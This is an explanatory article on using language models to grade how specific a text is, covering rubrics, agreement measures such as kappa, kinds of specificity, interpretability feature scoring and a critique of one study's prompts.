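# Using Language Models to Grade How Specific a Text Is, and How Far to Trust the Grades

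## What it means for one model to grade another's specificity

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers who study these models often want to know how specific their writing is, meaning how much exact detail it conveys. Human readers rated this for years, but many researchers now have a second language model read and grade the text. This is one use of a technique called LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model.

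In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) asked ten small models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, to argue about everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a close friend who often stays at your place keeps eating your food and using your things without asking, and you must decide whether to confront them. One model argued that everyone deserves respect for their space and belongings, and that speaking up protects your right to set limits. GPT-4o, a larger commercial model from OpenAI, then graded such arguments using a description of five levels of specificity. Nair and Wang wrote two versions of that description. In one, 4 out of 5 means "Very specific; well-defined, with clear context and details", and GPT-4o had to give a brief reason for its score.

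Readers could disagree about whether the passage about the friend deserves a 2 or a 4, because it takes a clear position on the dilemma but doesn't name a particular occasion or say what the friend took. This matters because Nair and Wang used grades of this kind to find that a model's arguments for a value tended to be more specific the less the model favoured that value. That finding would mean something different if the grades measured something other than specificity.

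### The parts of a grading set-up

The generator is the model that writes the text, and the judge is the model that grades it. The rubric is the set of criteria and score descriptions that the judge receives with the text. In single-text scoring, the judge receives one text and gives it a number or label, as GPT-4o did. In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two texts and picks the one with more of the quality being graded, or marks a tie.

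Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that in pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts: 10 texts make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Scoring each text on its own avoids this, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the researcher changes the judge. The two formats can still agree well. When Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's single scores into pairwise verdicts, the verdicts matched GPT-4's direct comparisons in 97% of cases where neither format gave a tie. With ties counted, the match fell to 70%, so most disagreements were cases where only one format gave a tie, and few were cases where the two formats picked opposite winners.

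The judge can be the model that generated the text, a related model, or an unrelated one. A related judge might be a larger model from the same family or a model trained on the generator's output. GPT-4o was unrelated to the small models in Nair and Wang's study, which came from other developers. Researchers need to state the relationship because judges tend to favour text from related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured a bias of 23.6% towards the same model and 2.8% towards a model from a different series in the same family, though the texts came from student models trained on those models' data.

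### Why researchers use a model as the judge

Human rating is slow. In *Lightweight Decoding Strategies for Increasing Specificity*, Gero, Petridis and colleagues (2021) wanted to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less vague. They gave it openings such as "Cryptography is used by" and compared vague completions ("many applications") with more specific ones ("bitcoin wallet owners"). Two doctoral students in computer science scored every statement from 0 to 4, where 4 meant that it applied to the topic in particular. The experiment had seven conditions with 100 short statements in each, so the students, who had to know the subject, made 1,400 specificity ratings in total.

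Nair and Wang's main set has 1,360 dilemmas, and in one setting each of the ten models had to write ten arguments per dilemma, or about 136,000 arguments in total. At ten seconds per argument, one reader would need close to 380 hours to grade them all once. Cost was a constraint even with a model as judge. Nair and Wang note that using several judges could offset the bias of a single one but would cost more.

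Older automatic measures of text quality, such as BLEU and ROUGE, do not help much here. They count the words a text shares with a reference answer, usually one a person wrote. Zheng and colleagues rejected them for open-ended questions, which have no reference answer. These measures are even less suited to grading specificity, because two texts can be equally specific and share hardly any details.

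### From trained predictors to prompted judges

Automatic grading of specificity predates the use of language models as graders. Li and Nenkova (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Prediction of Sentence Specificity*, introduced SpeciTeller, a tool that rates single sentences from 0 (most general) to 1 (most detailed). They illustrate the task with two sentences about cheating in school tests. In the general one, evidence of widespread cheating has turned up in several states. In the specific one, California's education department suspects adults of correcting wrong answers at 40 schools. The University of Pennsylvania page for the tool lists scores of 0.0475 for the general sentence and 0.898 for the specific one.

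Li and Nenkova first trained SpeciTeller on 2,796 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The sentences came in neighbouring pairs, and annotators had marked the second sentence of each pair as giving an instance of something in the first. Li and Nenkova inferred specificity labels from these annotations, treating the first sentence as general and the second as specific, then added 34,000 sentences that the program had labelled itself. SpeciTeller uses mostly shallow cues: sentence length, the share of numbers and capital letters, word rarity, and which clusters of related words appear. On 885 news sentences labelled by people, it was right 81.58% of the time, compared with 77.40% for the best earlier system and 54.58% for always guessing the more common label.

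That is a respectable result for news. But Ko, Durrett and Li, in *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction*, observed that such systems predict only two or three coarse labels and are tailored to the kind of text they were trained on. The first criticism still largely applies to SpeciTeller, even though it outputs decimals, because they measure its confidence that a sentence belongs in the "specific" class. It can assign high confidence to a sentence that is not very specific.

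In 2023 researchers began to replace the training set with an instruction. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. They listed "level of detail" in the prompt as one of six qualities, along with others such as helpfulness and accuracy, but asked for only one overall score from 1 to 10, so nobody can recover a separate grade for specificity. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, came closer to what a specificity grader needs. They described one quality at a time in ordinary words, had the model write its own steps for evaluating it, and asked for a score on a form, usually from 1 to 5. A researcher can grade a new quality by rewriting the description, without any training.

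Nair and Wang's rubrics have the same form. Such rubrics are convenient, but a judge will return a score even when the rubric is new and has no test set or accuracy figure. This was less of a problem for SpeciTeller's users, because a trained predictor comes with both.

### Reliability and validity

The reliability of a specificity grade is how closely repeated or parallel gradings of the same text agree, and its validity is how well it reflects how specific the text is. A judge model that gave every text a 4 would be perfectly reliable, but its grades would be worthless as a measure of specificity.

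Choosing a judge by its repeatability alone can select a biased one. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders, and repeated the test for 16 of them. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most consistent of the 16, with a repeatability score of 0.992 out of 1. It also had the worst position bias of all 21, meaning that its verdicts depended on the order of the answers. Answers in one of the two positions won about 69% of the time, whereas a judge unaffected by order would have split the wins evenly.

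Norman and colleagues tested verdicts on which answer was better overall, not on which was more specific. But verdicts about detail can go wrong in the same way. Zheng and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and judged whichever came first to be more detailed.

Scoring texts one at a time avoids order effects, but the grades can still reflect something other than what the researcher meant to measure. Nair and Wang examined why arguments for less favoured values scored higher and found that some of them included counterarguments. The rubric behind those scores counts an argument's levels of support, from its most general point to its most particular. A counterargument can add a level without adding any exact facts. Whether this counts as an error depends on which meaning of specificity the researcher had in mind.

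Other judges are not even reliable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) put each question to its judges 50 times and traced 44.7% of the variation in scores to noise within the judge. This much noise also limits validity, because a score that changes when the text has not changed partly reflects something other than the text.

The literature does not always distinguish reliability from validity. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists "judgment validity" as a component of reliability, so a reader who sees a judge called "reliable" should check what was measured.

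### Measuring agreement

Most of these checks compare two sets of grades. Agreement between different runs of the same judge is evidence about the judge's reliability, while agreement between the judge and human readers is evidence about its validity, as far as the readers can be trusted.

The obvious measure is the percentage of texts on which the two raters agree, and it flatters them, because raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

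kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge and a human reader agree on 85% of texts. If they would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. If they would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.25.

The 50% case is close to what Zheng and colleagues found. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 and human experts preferred the same answer 85% of the time, while random choices would have matched half the time. The 80% case arises when nearly all the texts get the same label. Suppose the judge and the reader each label about 89% of the texts "specific" and the rest "vague". By chance, they would both choose "specific" for 79% of the texts and "vague" for about 1%, which makes 80%. A judge that labeled every text "specific"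 would have even higher raw agreement with this reader, 89%, but its kappa would be exactly 0. This problem is likely when the generator being graded rarely produces vague text.

The percentage and the chance figure must also describe the same set of answers. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. But the kappa formula does not give 0.48 for 85% agreement and the chance level they cite, one third. Their 85% leaves out the pairs that human readers called a tie, while a chance level of one third treats a tie as a possible answer. With that chance level, a kappa of 0.48 implies a raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. On those figures, leaving out ties accounts for somewhat more of the gap than chance does.

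For grades on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The two doctoral students who rated GPT-2's completions reached a weighted kappa of 0.53 on specificity, which Gero and colleagues describe as good agreement, and 0.35 on whether the statements made sense. Although both were experts working with a short scale and a clear definition, their ratings were still some way short of full agreement.

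When only the order of the texts matters, researchers report a rank correlation, usually Spearman's. It is 1 when two raters put the texts in the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other. It doesn't depend on how harsh or generous a rater is, so a judge that scored every text exactly one point too high would still get a 1. Liu and colleagues used it to compare GPT-4's grades for news summaries with human ratings of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, but not specificity. The correlation averaged 0.514 across the four qualities, compared with 0.205 for the best ROUGE measure.

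## Choosing which kind of specificity to measure

Researchers use the word "specificity" for at least four qualities. In the work on SpeciTeller, it means the amount of exact detail in a sentence. In other work, it means how narrowly a text names things, how closely a reply fits the conversation so far, or how well a description fits the one thing it describes. Nair and Wang measure yet another quality, the number of levels of support in an argument. A text can score high on one of these qualities and low on another, so a researcher has to pick one before writing a rubric.

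### Exact detail in a sentence

Ko and colleagues quote a dictionary definition of specificity, "quality of belonging or relating uniquely to a particular subject", but note that researchers often use a simpler one, the level of detail in a sentence. The two sentences about cheating in school tests differ in their level of detail.

*Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias, 2026) defines specificity as the amount and precision of detail. One sentence can contain more details than another, but less precise ones. "Restart the server one evening next week, after the backup, and tell the team" contains several rough details, while "Restart the server at 06:14" contains one exact detail. The definition doesn't establish which sentence is more specific, so the rubric needs a rule for ranking them.

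Human readers don't settle which kind of specificity to measure either. D'Antonio and colleagues asked three non-experts to rate 80 sentences of software documentation from 1 to 5. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from about 0.20 to 0.30 on sentences from one source and from 0.07 to 0.49 on sentences from another. The instructions defined specificity by concrete details, identifiable entities and explicit information about how to do something. A sentence can have one of these without the others, so even careful raters may have disagreed because they weighed them differently, though the study did not test this.

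Automatic tools for grading exact detail also disagree. D'Antonio and colleagues ran SpeciTeller and a later version of Ko and colleagues' predictor on Wikipedia and three sets of software documentation. SpeciTeller gave Wikipedia the highest average score of the four, but the predictor ranked it third. The rank correlation between the two tools was 0.51 on Wikipedia sentences and −0.07 on the documentation for Ansible, a program for managing servers. The later version of the predictor matched human ratings less closely than the published one had, which may partly explain the disagreement. Even so, a researcher who swapped one tool for the other could reach a different conclusion about which documents are vague.

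### Granularity

Granularity is the level of abstraction at which a text refers to people, things or events. "Tony Hawk" is finer than "a skateboarder", which is finer than "a sportsman". Numbers have granularity too. *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (2022) contrasts being born in 1961 with being born in the 1960s.

Using a finer term usually makes a sentence more specific, but a sentence can also become more specific without one. D'Antonio and colleagues give the example of replacing "software" with "nginx", a web server program, which makes the sentence both finer and more specific. Adding when or why to restart nginx makes the sentence more specific still, but the term is no finer.

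In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) built a tool that measures granularity without a judge model. GranuScore turns each noun phrase into a point in a space where broad concepts lie near the centre and narrow ones lie farther out. It learned this layout from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to particular. It then compares the point with 999 fixed reference points, and a set of decision trees turns the comparisons into a raw score. The tool converts that score into a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns, so a lower score means a more specific phrase. A sentence's score is the average of its noun phrases' scores. For example, "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29.32, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 81.60.

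Ellinger and colleagues tested the tool on sets of answers that ran from fine to coarse. It ordered 83.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that graded each answer from 1 to 4. GPT-4.1 mini often gave several answers the same grade, and each tie counted as an error. On a correlation measure that leaves out ties, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.70 and the tool scored 0.56, though leaving out ties also removes many of the harder pairs. A judge used to grade granularity should probably have more than four levels to choose from.

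The same study shows that granularity and exact detail relate differently to length. Word count ordered the pairs correctly only 50.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. But in four sets of sentences that people had rated for specificity, word count had rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.68 with the ratings. Adding GranuScore to length increased the explained variation in the ratings from 24% to 36% on tweets and from 52% to 56% on Yelp reviews.

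GranuScore depends on WordNet, so it may do worse in fields that WordNet covers poorly, possibly including technical documentation. Ellinger and colleagues also did not compare its scores with direct human ratings of granularity.

### Fit to the conversation

In chatbot research, "specific" has often meant specific to what the other speaker has just said. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) evaluated Google's chatbot Meena by asking crowd workers whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is not specific, because it would suit dozens of other conversations, but a reply about not getting enough of Roger Federer is.

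They added this question because a chatbot can make sense by being vague. To show this, they wrote a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers judged 70% of its replies sensible and none of them specific. The workers found specificity harder to judge than sense. They agreed on specificity 66% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure like kappa) of 0.30, compared with 76% and 0.42 for sense.

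Google kept the definition for its next chatbot, LaMDA. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) give the example of a user who loves the Eurovision song contest. The reply "Me too" scores 0 for specificity, and "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" scores 1. The second reply mostly repeats the topic and adds hardly any exact detail, so a judge grading detail would put it near the bottom of the scale. Thoppilan and colleagues added a separate rating for how interesting a reply is, because their definition counts even an obvious answer as specific, such as telling someone to throw a ball by picking it up and then throwing it.

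LaMDA was also an early example of a language model used to grade its own output. Five crowd workers labelled each reply in a set of 6,400 dialogues, and a reply counted as specific if at least three of them labelled it specific. Thoppilan and colleagues then trained LaMDA on these labels to both write several candidate replies and estimate how likely each was to be sensible, specific and interesting. It chose the reply with the highest weighted total, in which sensibleness counted three times as much as specificity or interestingness.

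In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) took the term "specificity" from LaMDA and warned that it did not refer to how concrete the language is. They measured it by the probability that another chatbot model assigned to a reply as the next turn. Their own system had to answer using a passage from Wikipedia. When they deleted words from the passage before the system read it, its replies fitted the conversation better but were less faithful to the passage. Deleting words from the conversation had the opposite effect. A system could therefore get a top score for faithfulness by copying the whole passage, with all its exact details, however badly that suited the conversation.

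### Fit of a description to its subject

A description can be detailed and still fail to single out what it describes. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) scores these two qualities separately. Models classified images and explained their choices, and a judge model scored the explanations from 1 to 5. The "specificity" score was for precise details of the image, and the "local discriminativeness" score was for features that set the chosen class apart from the alternatives. A red collar with a silver tag is a precise detail, but it doesn't help tell a beagle from a pug. On 192 trials that three researchers also scored, the judge's discriminativeness scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human average.

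A well-known example of using a judge to score this kind of fit is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). The researchers studied the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate "features", each active on some pieces of text and inactive on others. They described one feature, for example, as responding to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They called a feature specific if the concept in its description was reliably present whenever the feature was active.

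To measure this, they gave Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, texts on which a feature had been active, with the relevant words highlighted. It scored how well the description matched each text:

- **0:** the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- **1:** it relates to the passage only vaguely, or not near the highlighted words.
- **2:** it relates loosely to the highlighted words, or to the passage near them.
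- **3:** it "cleanly identifies the activating text".

Claude 3 Opus scored roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features. The texts all matched a feature's description closely when the feature was strongly active, but less closely when it was weakly active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggest that weak activity might mean the model is less confident the concept is present, or that the text is about a related idea. They also suggest that the autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, or that the description might be slightly wrong. They were not very worried about the weak cases, because strong activations affect the model's behaviour most.

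The researchers picked these four features because they were easy to describe. In a separate test, randomly chosen features still scored higher than individual neurons, the model's basic units.

These scores are a weak measure of how detailed the descriptions were. Claude 3 Opus only scored texts on which the feature had been active, so a description that was too broad could still match them well. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that a description's breadth can be tested by having a model write new texts from it, because many of them will fail to activate the feature if the description is too broad. When a model instead uses the description to recognise existing examples, it will miss some of them if the description is too narrow. A researcher who wants to avoid both faults needs both tests.

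### Later work on scoring descriptions

*Scaling Monosemanticity* was published in May 2024, though a copy appeared on a preprint server in May 2026. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), researchers still often use its format, in which a judge rates texts against a description on a scale from 0 to 3. But most of the later evidence comes from related tasks in which a judge uses a description to predict where a feature will be active.

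In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If yes and no answers were evenly split, 97.3% agreement would give a correlation of about 0.95, so one answer was probably much more common and much of the agreement may be due to chance.

Templeton and colleagues left largely open whether a feature responds to all the texts that fit its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, and checked whether the feature responded. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with description scores of at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. Poor imitation did not explain the failures, since human readers found 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real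 examples, and said the same of 83% of real examples.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares trained language models with copies whose parameters were replaced with random numbers. In many settings, descriptions of the random models' features scored about as well as those of the trained models' features. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular words, which are easy to describe. A description can therefore fit a feature and score well even if the model has learned nothing interesting.

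Test data can also give away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines a test in which a judge reads a description and a text with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the description. The software that prepared the texts marked an average of 3.6 words where the right answer was no and 1.9 where it was yes. Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks and ignores the description and the words. When given the number of marks in the "no" texts, the rule reached an accuracy of 0.969 on 500 features of GPT-2, with "yes" and "no" texts weighted equally. The language models that originally did the scoring reached 0.838. A version of the rule that used only the marks reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

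The judges weren't necessarily counting marks. When Chen removed the difference in marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of the one original judge in that test hardly changed. Chen also didn't find that the shortcuts had put features in the wrong order, though the test was weak and missed a shortcut that Chen had planted. The study does show that an accuracy of 0.84 means little unless the researcher knows how accurate a rule that ignores the description would be. Chen recommends reporting the accuracy of the best such rule beside every score. For a judge of exact detail, the obvious candidate is a rule that only counts words.

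### One pair of answers, two orders

Suppose someone writes to an animal shelter's chatbot that they live in a small flat and would like to know about the dog in pen 4. Here are two possible answers:

- **Answer A:** "She's a Jack Russell terrier."
- **Answer B:** "This dog sleeps 14 hours a day, barks about twice a week and needs a 20-minute walk, so she'd be fine in a small flat."

| Quality | Higher answer | Reason |
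|---|---|---|
| Exact detail | B | It gives three figures about the dog, while A gives only her breed. |
| Granularity | A | "Jack Russell terrier" is narrower than "dog". |
| Fit to the conversation | B | It deals with the small flat. |
| Fit to the dog | A | A visitor could find her by her breed, but not by how long she sleeps. |

The result for fit to the conversation depends on using a scale with several levels, because both answers might pass on a yes-or-no scale like Meena's. The result for fit to the dog depends on the other dogs. In a shelter with six Jack Russells, answer A would no longer be enough to identify her.

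So a researcher comparing a model that writes like A with one that writes like B could report either as more specific, even if the judge made no mistakes.

### Choosing by the decision the score will serve

Which kind of specificity to measure depends on how the score will be used. For filtering out vague text, exact detail is the natural choice. D'Antonio and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ko and colleagues trained one chatbot on data with the most general examples removed and another on data with the shortest examples removed. Raters found the first chatbot more informative in 38.9% of comparisons and the second in 29.0%, with the rest tied.

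Granularity matters more when deciding how precisely a model should answer a question it may get wrong. Ellinger and colleagues found that wrong answers were slightly finer on average than correct ones, with GranuScores of 66.0 and 69.6. The questions behind the wrong answers were also finer, so fine wording may not have caused the errors. But a researcher who rewarded a model only for fine answers could be rewarding confident guesses.

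To choose among a chatbot's replies, a researcher needs a score for how well each reply fits the conversation. For labels and descriptions that must tell things apart, the researcher needs to show the judge the alternatives. If a text must contain particular facts, such as the dose in a medical instruction, a checklist of required details works better than any of these scores.

If the goal is to learn which text readers prefer, it is better to ask them directly than to measure specificity. In *When More Words Say Less* (2026), people tended to prefer image descriptions that others had judged more specific, even after allowing for length. But the correlation between preferences and specificity judgments was only 0.21.

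Even a well-chosen score may not improve the decisions based on it. D'Antonio and colleagues had two models rewrite 60 sentences to add detail, remove it or leave it unchanged. Each model wrote three versions of each sentence, and the researchers used SpeciTeller to pick the one that best matched the request. For one model, a human reviewer agreed with 83.3% of the picks, compared with 71.7% for always taking the first version. For the other, the figures were 56.7% and 51.7%, a difference small enough to be chance, even though SpeciTeller's scores tended to agree with the reviewer's ratings of that model's rewrites.

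## Writing a prompt that returns one score

After choosing a definition of specificity, researchers have to word it so that a judge can apply it. Nair and Wang printed their prompts in full, so readers can see how a moral argument was scored and check whether the score measures what Nair and Wang took it to measure.

### From a long answer to a score

The questions came from two sets. DailyDilemmas supplied the 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the human values behind each action. OpinionQA supplied 63 survey questions on public issues such as crime, automation and health, without a list of values. The ten models were five small open models, each in its original version and one its developers had trained further to follow instructions.

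Each model answered the dilemmas in two ways. In the short form, it only picked an action. Nair and Wang used TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games, to work out from these picks how strongly the model preferred each of 301 values. Every value starts with a rating of 25. When the model picks an action, the ratings of the values behind it go up and the ratings of those behind the other action go down.

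In the long form, the model had to write exactly 5, 10 or 20 arguments about the question, starting with those that reflected the values it preferred. GPT-4o then did three jobs:

1. It split each long answer into separate arguments and discarded the overall stance.
2. It chose five values from the list of 301 for each argument.
3. It scored each argument's specificity from 1 to 5.

Nair and Wang then compared each value's specificity with the model's preference for it. With ten arguments per answer on DailyDilemmas, most models tended to give more specific arguments for the values they preferred less. For most of them, this negative correlation was stronger after the further training. The pattern did not hold for Mistral 7B or OLMo 7B.

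All the reported results come from the path-based prompt, one of the two specificity prompts. The other, an attribute-based prompt, appears in the appendix without results.

### The path-based prompt

This prompt treats an argument as a tree. Each sentence or part of the argument is a node, and a link joins two nodes when one supports the other. The root is the most general statement and the leaves are the most specific points. GPT-4o had to find the longest path from the root to a leaf and report its length as a score from 1 to 5.

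The prompt has no rule for turning a path into a score. It doesn't specify whether to count the statements or the links between them, or how to score a path of six. Instead, it describes level 1 as "shallow, with minimal levels of detail", level 3 as "moderate depth with balanced detail", and level 5 as "highly specific with deep supporting details". A judge could skip the tree and pick a level from its general impression of how detailed the argument is. Nobody can tell from the scores which method GPT-4o used, because the prompt doesn't ask for the tree in the answer.

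The tree also depends on the assumption that specific statements support general ones, which moral arguments often break. The assumption holds for "Your friend takes advantage of you, because he ate your dinner". But in "Everyone deserves respect, so your friend should ask first", the general statement supports the specific one. The prompt still requires the most general statement to be the root, so the root supports the statement below it instead of being supported by it.

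### The attribute-based prompt

Here GPT-4o had to consider three criteria, compare the argument with definitions of five levels, and return a score with a brief reason. The criteria were clarity (how easy the argument is to understand), detail (how specific and thorough it is) and context (whether it gives enough background or support).

Only the second criterion concerns exact detail. "Stealing is wrong" is clear but very general. The level definitions mix the same qualities. Level 3 requires only enough detail "to understand the core meaning", which "Stealing is wrong" arguably has. GPT-4o had to give a reason for its score, but the reason could rest on just one or two of the criteria, so it could justify a high score by clarity and context without citing any detail.

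Combining criteria also risks a halo effect, which psychologists have found in people: a good impression of one quality raises their ratings of others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of related effects in model judges, so its main tests had the judge assess each criterion separately. This precaution does not show how large the effect is for specificity, but it is easy to copy. A researcher who also wants to measure clarity can ask for a second score.

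### One argument under both prompts

The argument about the friend who eats your food has three points: everyone deserves respect for their space and belongings, the friend crosses a boundary by using your things without permission, and speaking up protects your right to set limits.

Read as a chain, the argument is three statements long, which gives a path-based score of 3. But the second and third statements could both attach directly to the first, which gives a 2. Counting links instead of statements lowers either score by one, so the path-based prompt allows a score of 1, 2 or 3. Under the attribute-based prompt, a 3 seems right because the core meaning is clear, though a stricter reader could give a 2 for missing details.

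Two changes to the argument show what each prompt rewards. The first replaces the middle point with "On Tuesday your friend ate your lasagne and took your bike without asking." The second keeps the original argument and adds: "Some would say a good friend lets it go. But letting it go would damage your trust, because resentment grows when nobody speaks up." These are scores by hand, reading each argument as a chain and counting statements:

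| Version | Path-based | Attribute-based | Exact details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 | None |
| With Tuesday's events | 3 | 4 | The day, the lasagne and the bike |
| With an objection and a reply | 5 | 3 | None |

The reply adds two levels to the path, because the damage to trust is a reason for speaking up and the resentment is a reason to expect that damage. Another reader might give somewhat different scores, but under the path-based prompt the lasagne can't raise a score, and an argument with no exact details gets the top one.

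### What the finding rests on

Similarly, counterarguments raised some of the scores in the study. Nair and Wang give an example from a Qwen model whose preference was 32.31 for respect, 29.05 for trust and 20.28 for avoiding conflict. One of its passages on avoiding conflict gave reasons to let the friend's behaviour continue, such as forgiveness, followed by the objection that this could erode respect and trust. In other cases, arguments for less preferred values had more parts, which Nair and Wang attribute to a greater need for persuasion.

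So the finding may be that small models argue both sides more often when they write about values they rank low, which would not mean that they give more exact detail. Nair and Wang don't report how many of the high-scoring passages contained counterarguments, so the size of the effect is unknown. Scoring the same arguments with a prompt for exact detail would help settle the question.

The passage about avoiding conflict also concludes in favor of respect and trust, yet its score counted towards avoiding conflict. GPT-4o had to choose five values for every argument, so one score could count towards several values, including one that the argument rejects.

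On OpinionQA the correlations were weaker and not statistically significant. Nair and Wang point out that the preferences came from everyday dilemmas, while the OpinionQA arguments were about public issues. That explanation is reasonable, and it means OpinionQA was not a fair test of the finding. But it also leaves only one set of questions supporting the finding.

GPT-4o did both the splitting and the scoring, so an error in splitting could carry over into the scores. For example, if it left an objection attached to an argument, it would score the two together. The preference side of the correlation is safer because it comes from the models' own choices between actions. Nair and Wang write that the annotations they inspected were generally accurate, but warn that bias in the judge could inflate specificity scores. They give no figure for agreement between GPT-4o and human readers.

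### How many levels to use

Researchers have tested several of the choices involved in writing a prompt that returns one score, but rarely for grading specificity. The evidence on how many levels the scoring scale should have is mixed.

*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark, ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. When compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores formed only three distinct groups (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10). The 2026 project therefore used a three-level scale.

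Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical. It was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10, and 0.840 from 0 to 100. Fewer levels did not always give better agreement, since the scale from 0 to 100 did better than the scale from 0 to 10. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the study was more a comparison of ranges than of how many levels a scale has. The best scale also varied with the task. The scale from 0 to 10 did best on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot questions, though on only 25 items.

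A more worrying finding of theirs for anyone grading detail is that the items models and people disagreed on most tended to depend on a single factual claim or niche detail. When a model missed it, the rest of the text was little help.

In *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026), a nine-level scale did slightly better than scales of five or seven levels. Five small models used each scale, with a description of every level, to score explanations of how an image classifier had reached its answer. The researchers added up the five scores and checked whether the totals ranked the explanations as people had. Where people had a clear preference, the totals matched it 67.3% of the time with five levels, 67.3% with seven and 70.7% with nine, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers included cases that people had called a tie, the figures were 55.1%, 54.9% and 56.9%. Part of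 the gain probably comes from the nine-level scale producing fewer tied totals, since a tied total always counts as a miss when people had a preference.

A scale with two or three levels is probably enough to filter out vague text. Ranking texts requires more levels or another way to break ties, as GPT-4.1 mini's many tied grades for granularity showed.

### Describing the levels and giving examples

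Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, removed parts of a prompt and measured what was lost. The full prompt had handwritten criteria for a score from 1 to 5 and a reference answer that deserved a 5. These are the correlations between the judges' scores and human scores:

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| No reference answer | 0.638 | 0.581 |
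| No criteria | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

GPT-4o's scores were almost as consistent across five runs with neither part (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.896) as with the full prompt (0.908). A researcher who checked only whether the scores repeated would therefore not notice that the prompt had become much worse.

Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only levels 1 and 5 worked at least as well as describing all five. Middle levels are hard to describe, and phrases such as "moderate depth with balanced detail" may do little to help a judge choose a score. Descriptions that a reader could check against the text might work better, but the study did not compare kinds of description.

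People and models can interpret even a short scale differently. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) scored 1,200 texts using the same instructions and 0 to 2 scale as their judge, OLMo 2 32B. Their agreement with the judge, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.779 on whether a text contained a given concept but only 0.456 on whether it followed its instruction. In 176 cases the judge gave a 2 where a person had given a 1, and many of these texts were too general, like a reply to "Explain a belief" that only defined the word "belief". A judge of specificity could easily make the same mistake unless the prompt shows that a general answer gets a low score.

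A researcher can include short sample passages with their scores in the prompt, since specificity has no correct answer to use as a reference. The samples should be about equally long, so that they do not lead the judge to give longer texts higher scores.

### Explaining before or after the score

Asking for an explanation before the score seems to help most when the rubric is weak. Yamauchi and colleagues found that, with the full prompt, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was almost the same with an explanation (0.666) as without one (0.664). When they removed the criteria and the reference answer, the correlation was 0.487 with an explanation and 0.422 without.

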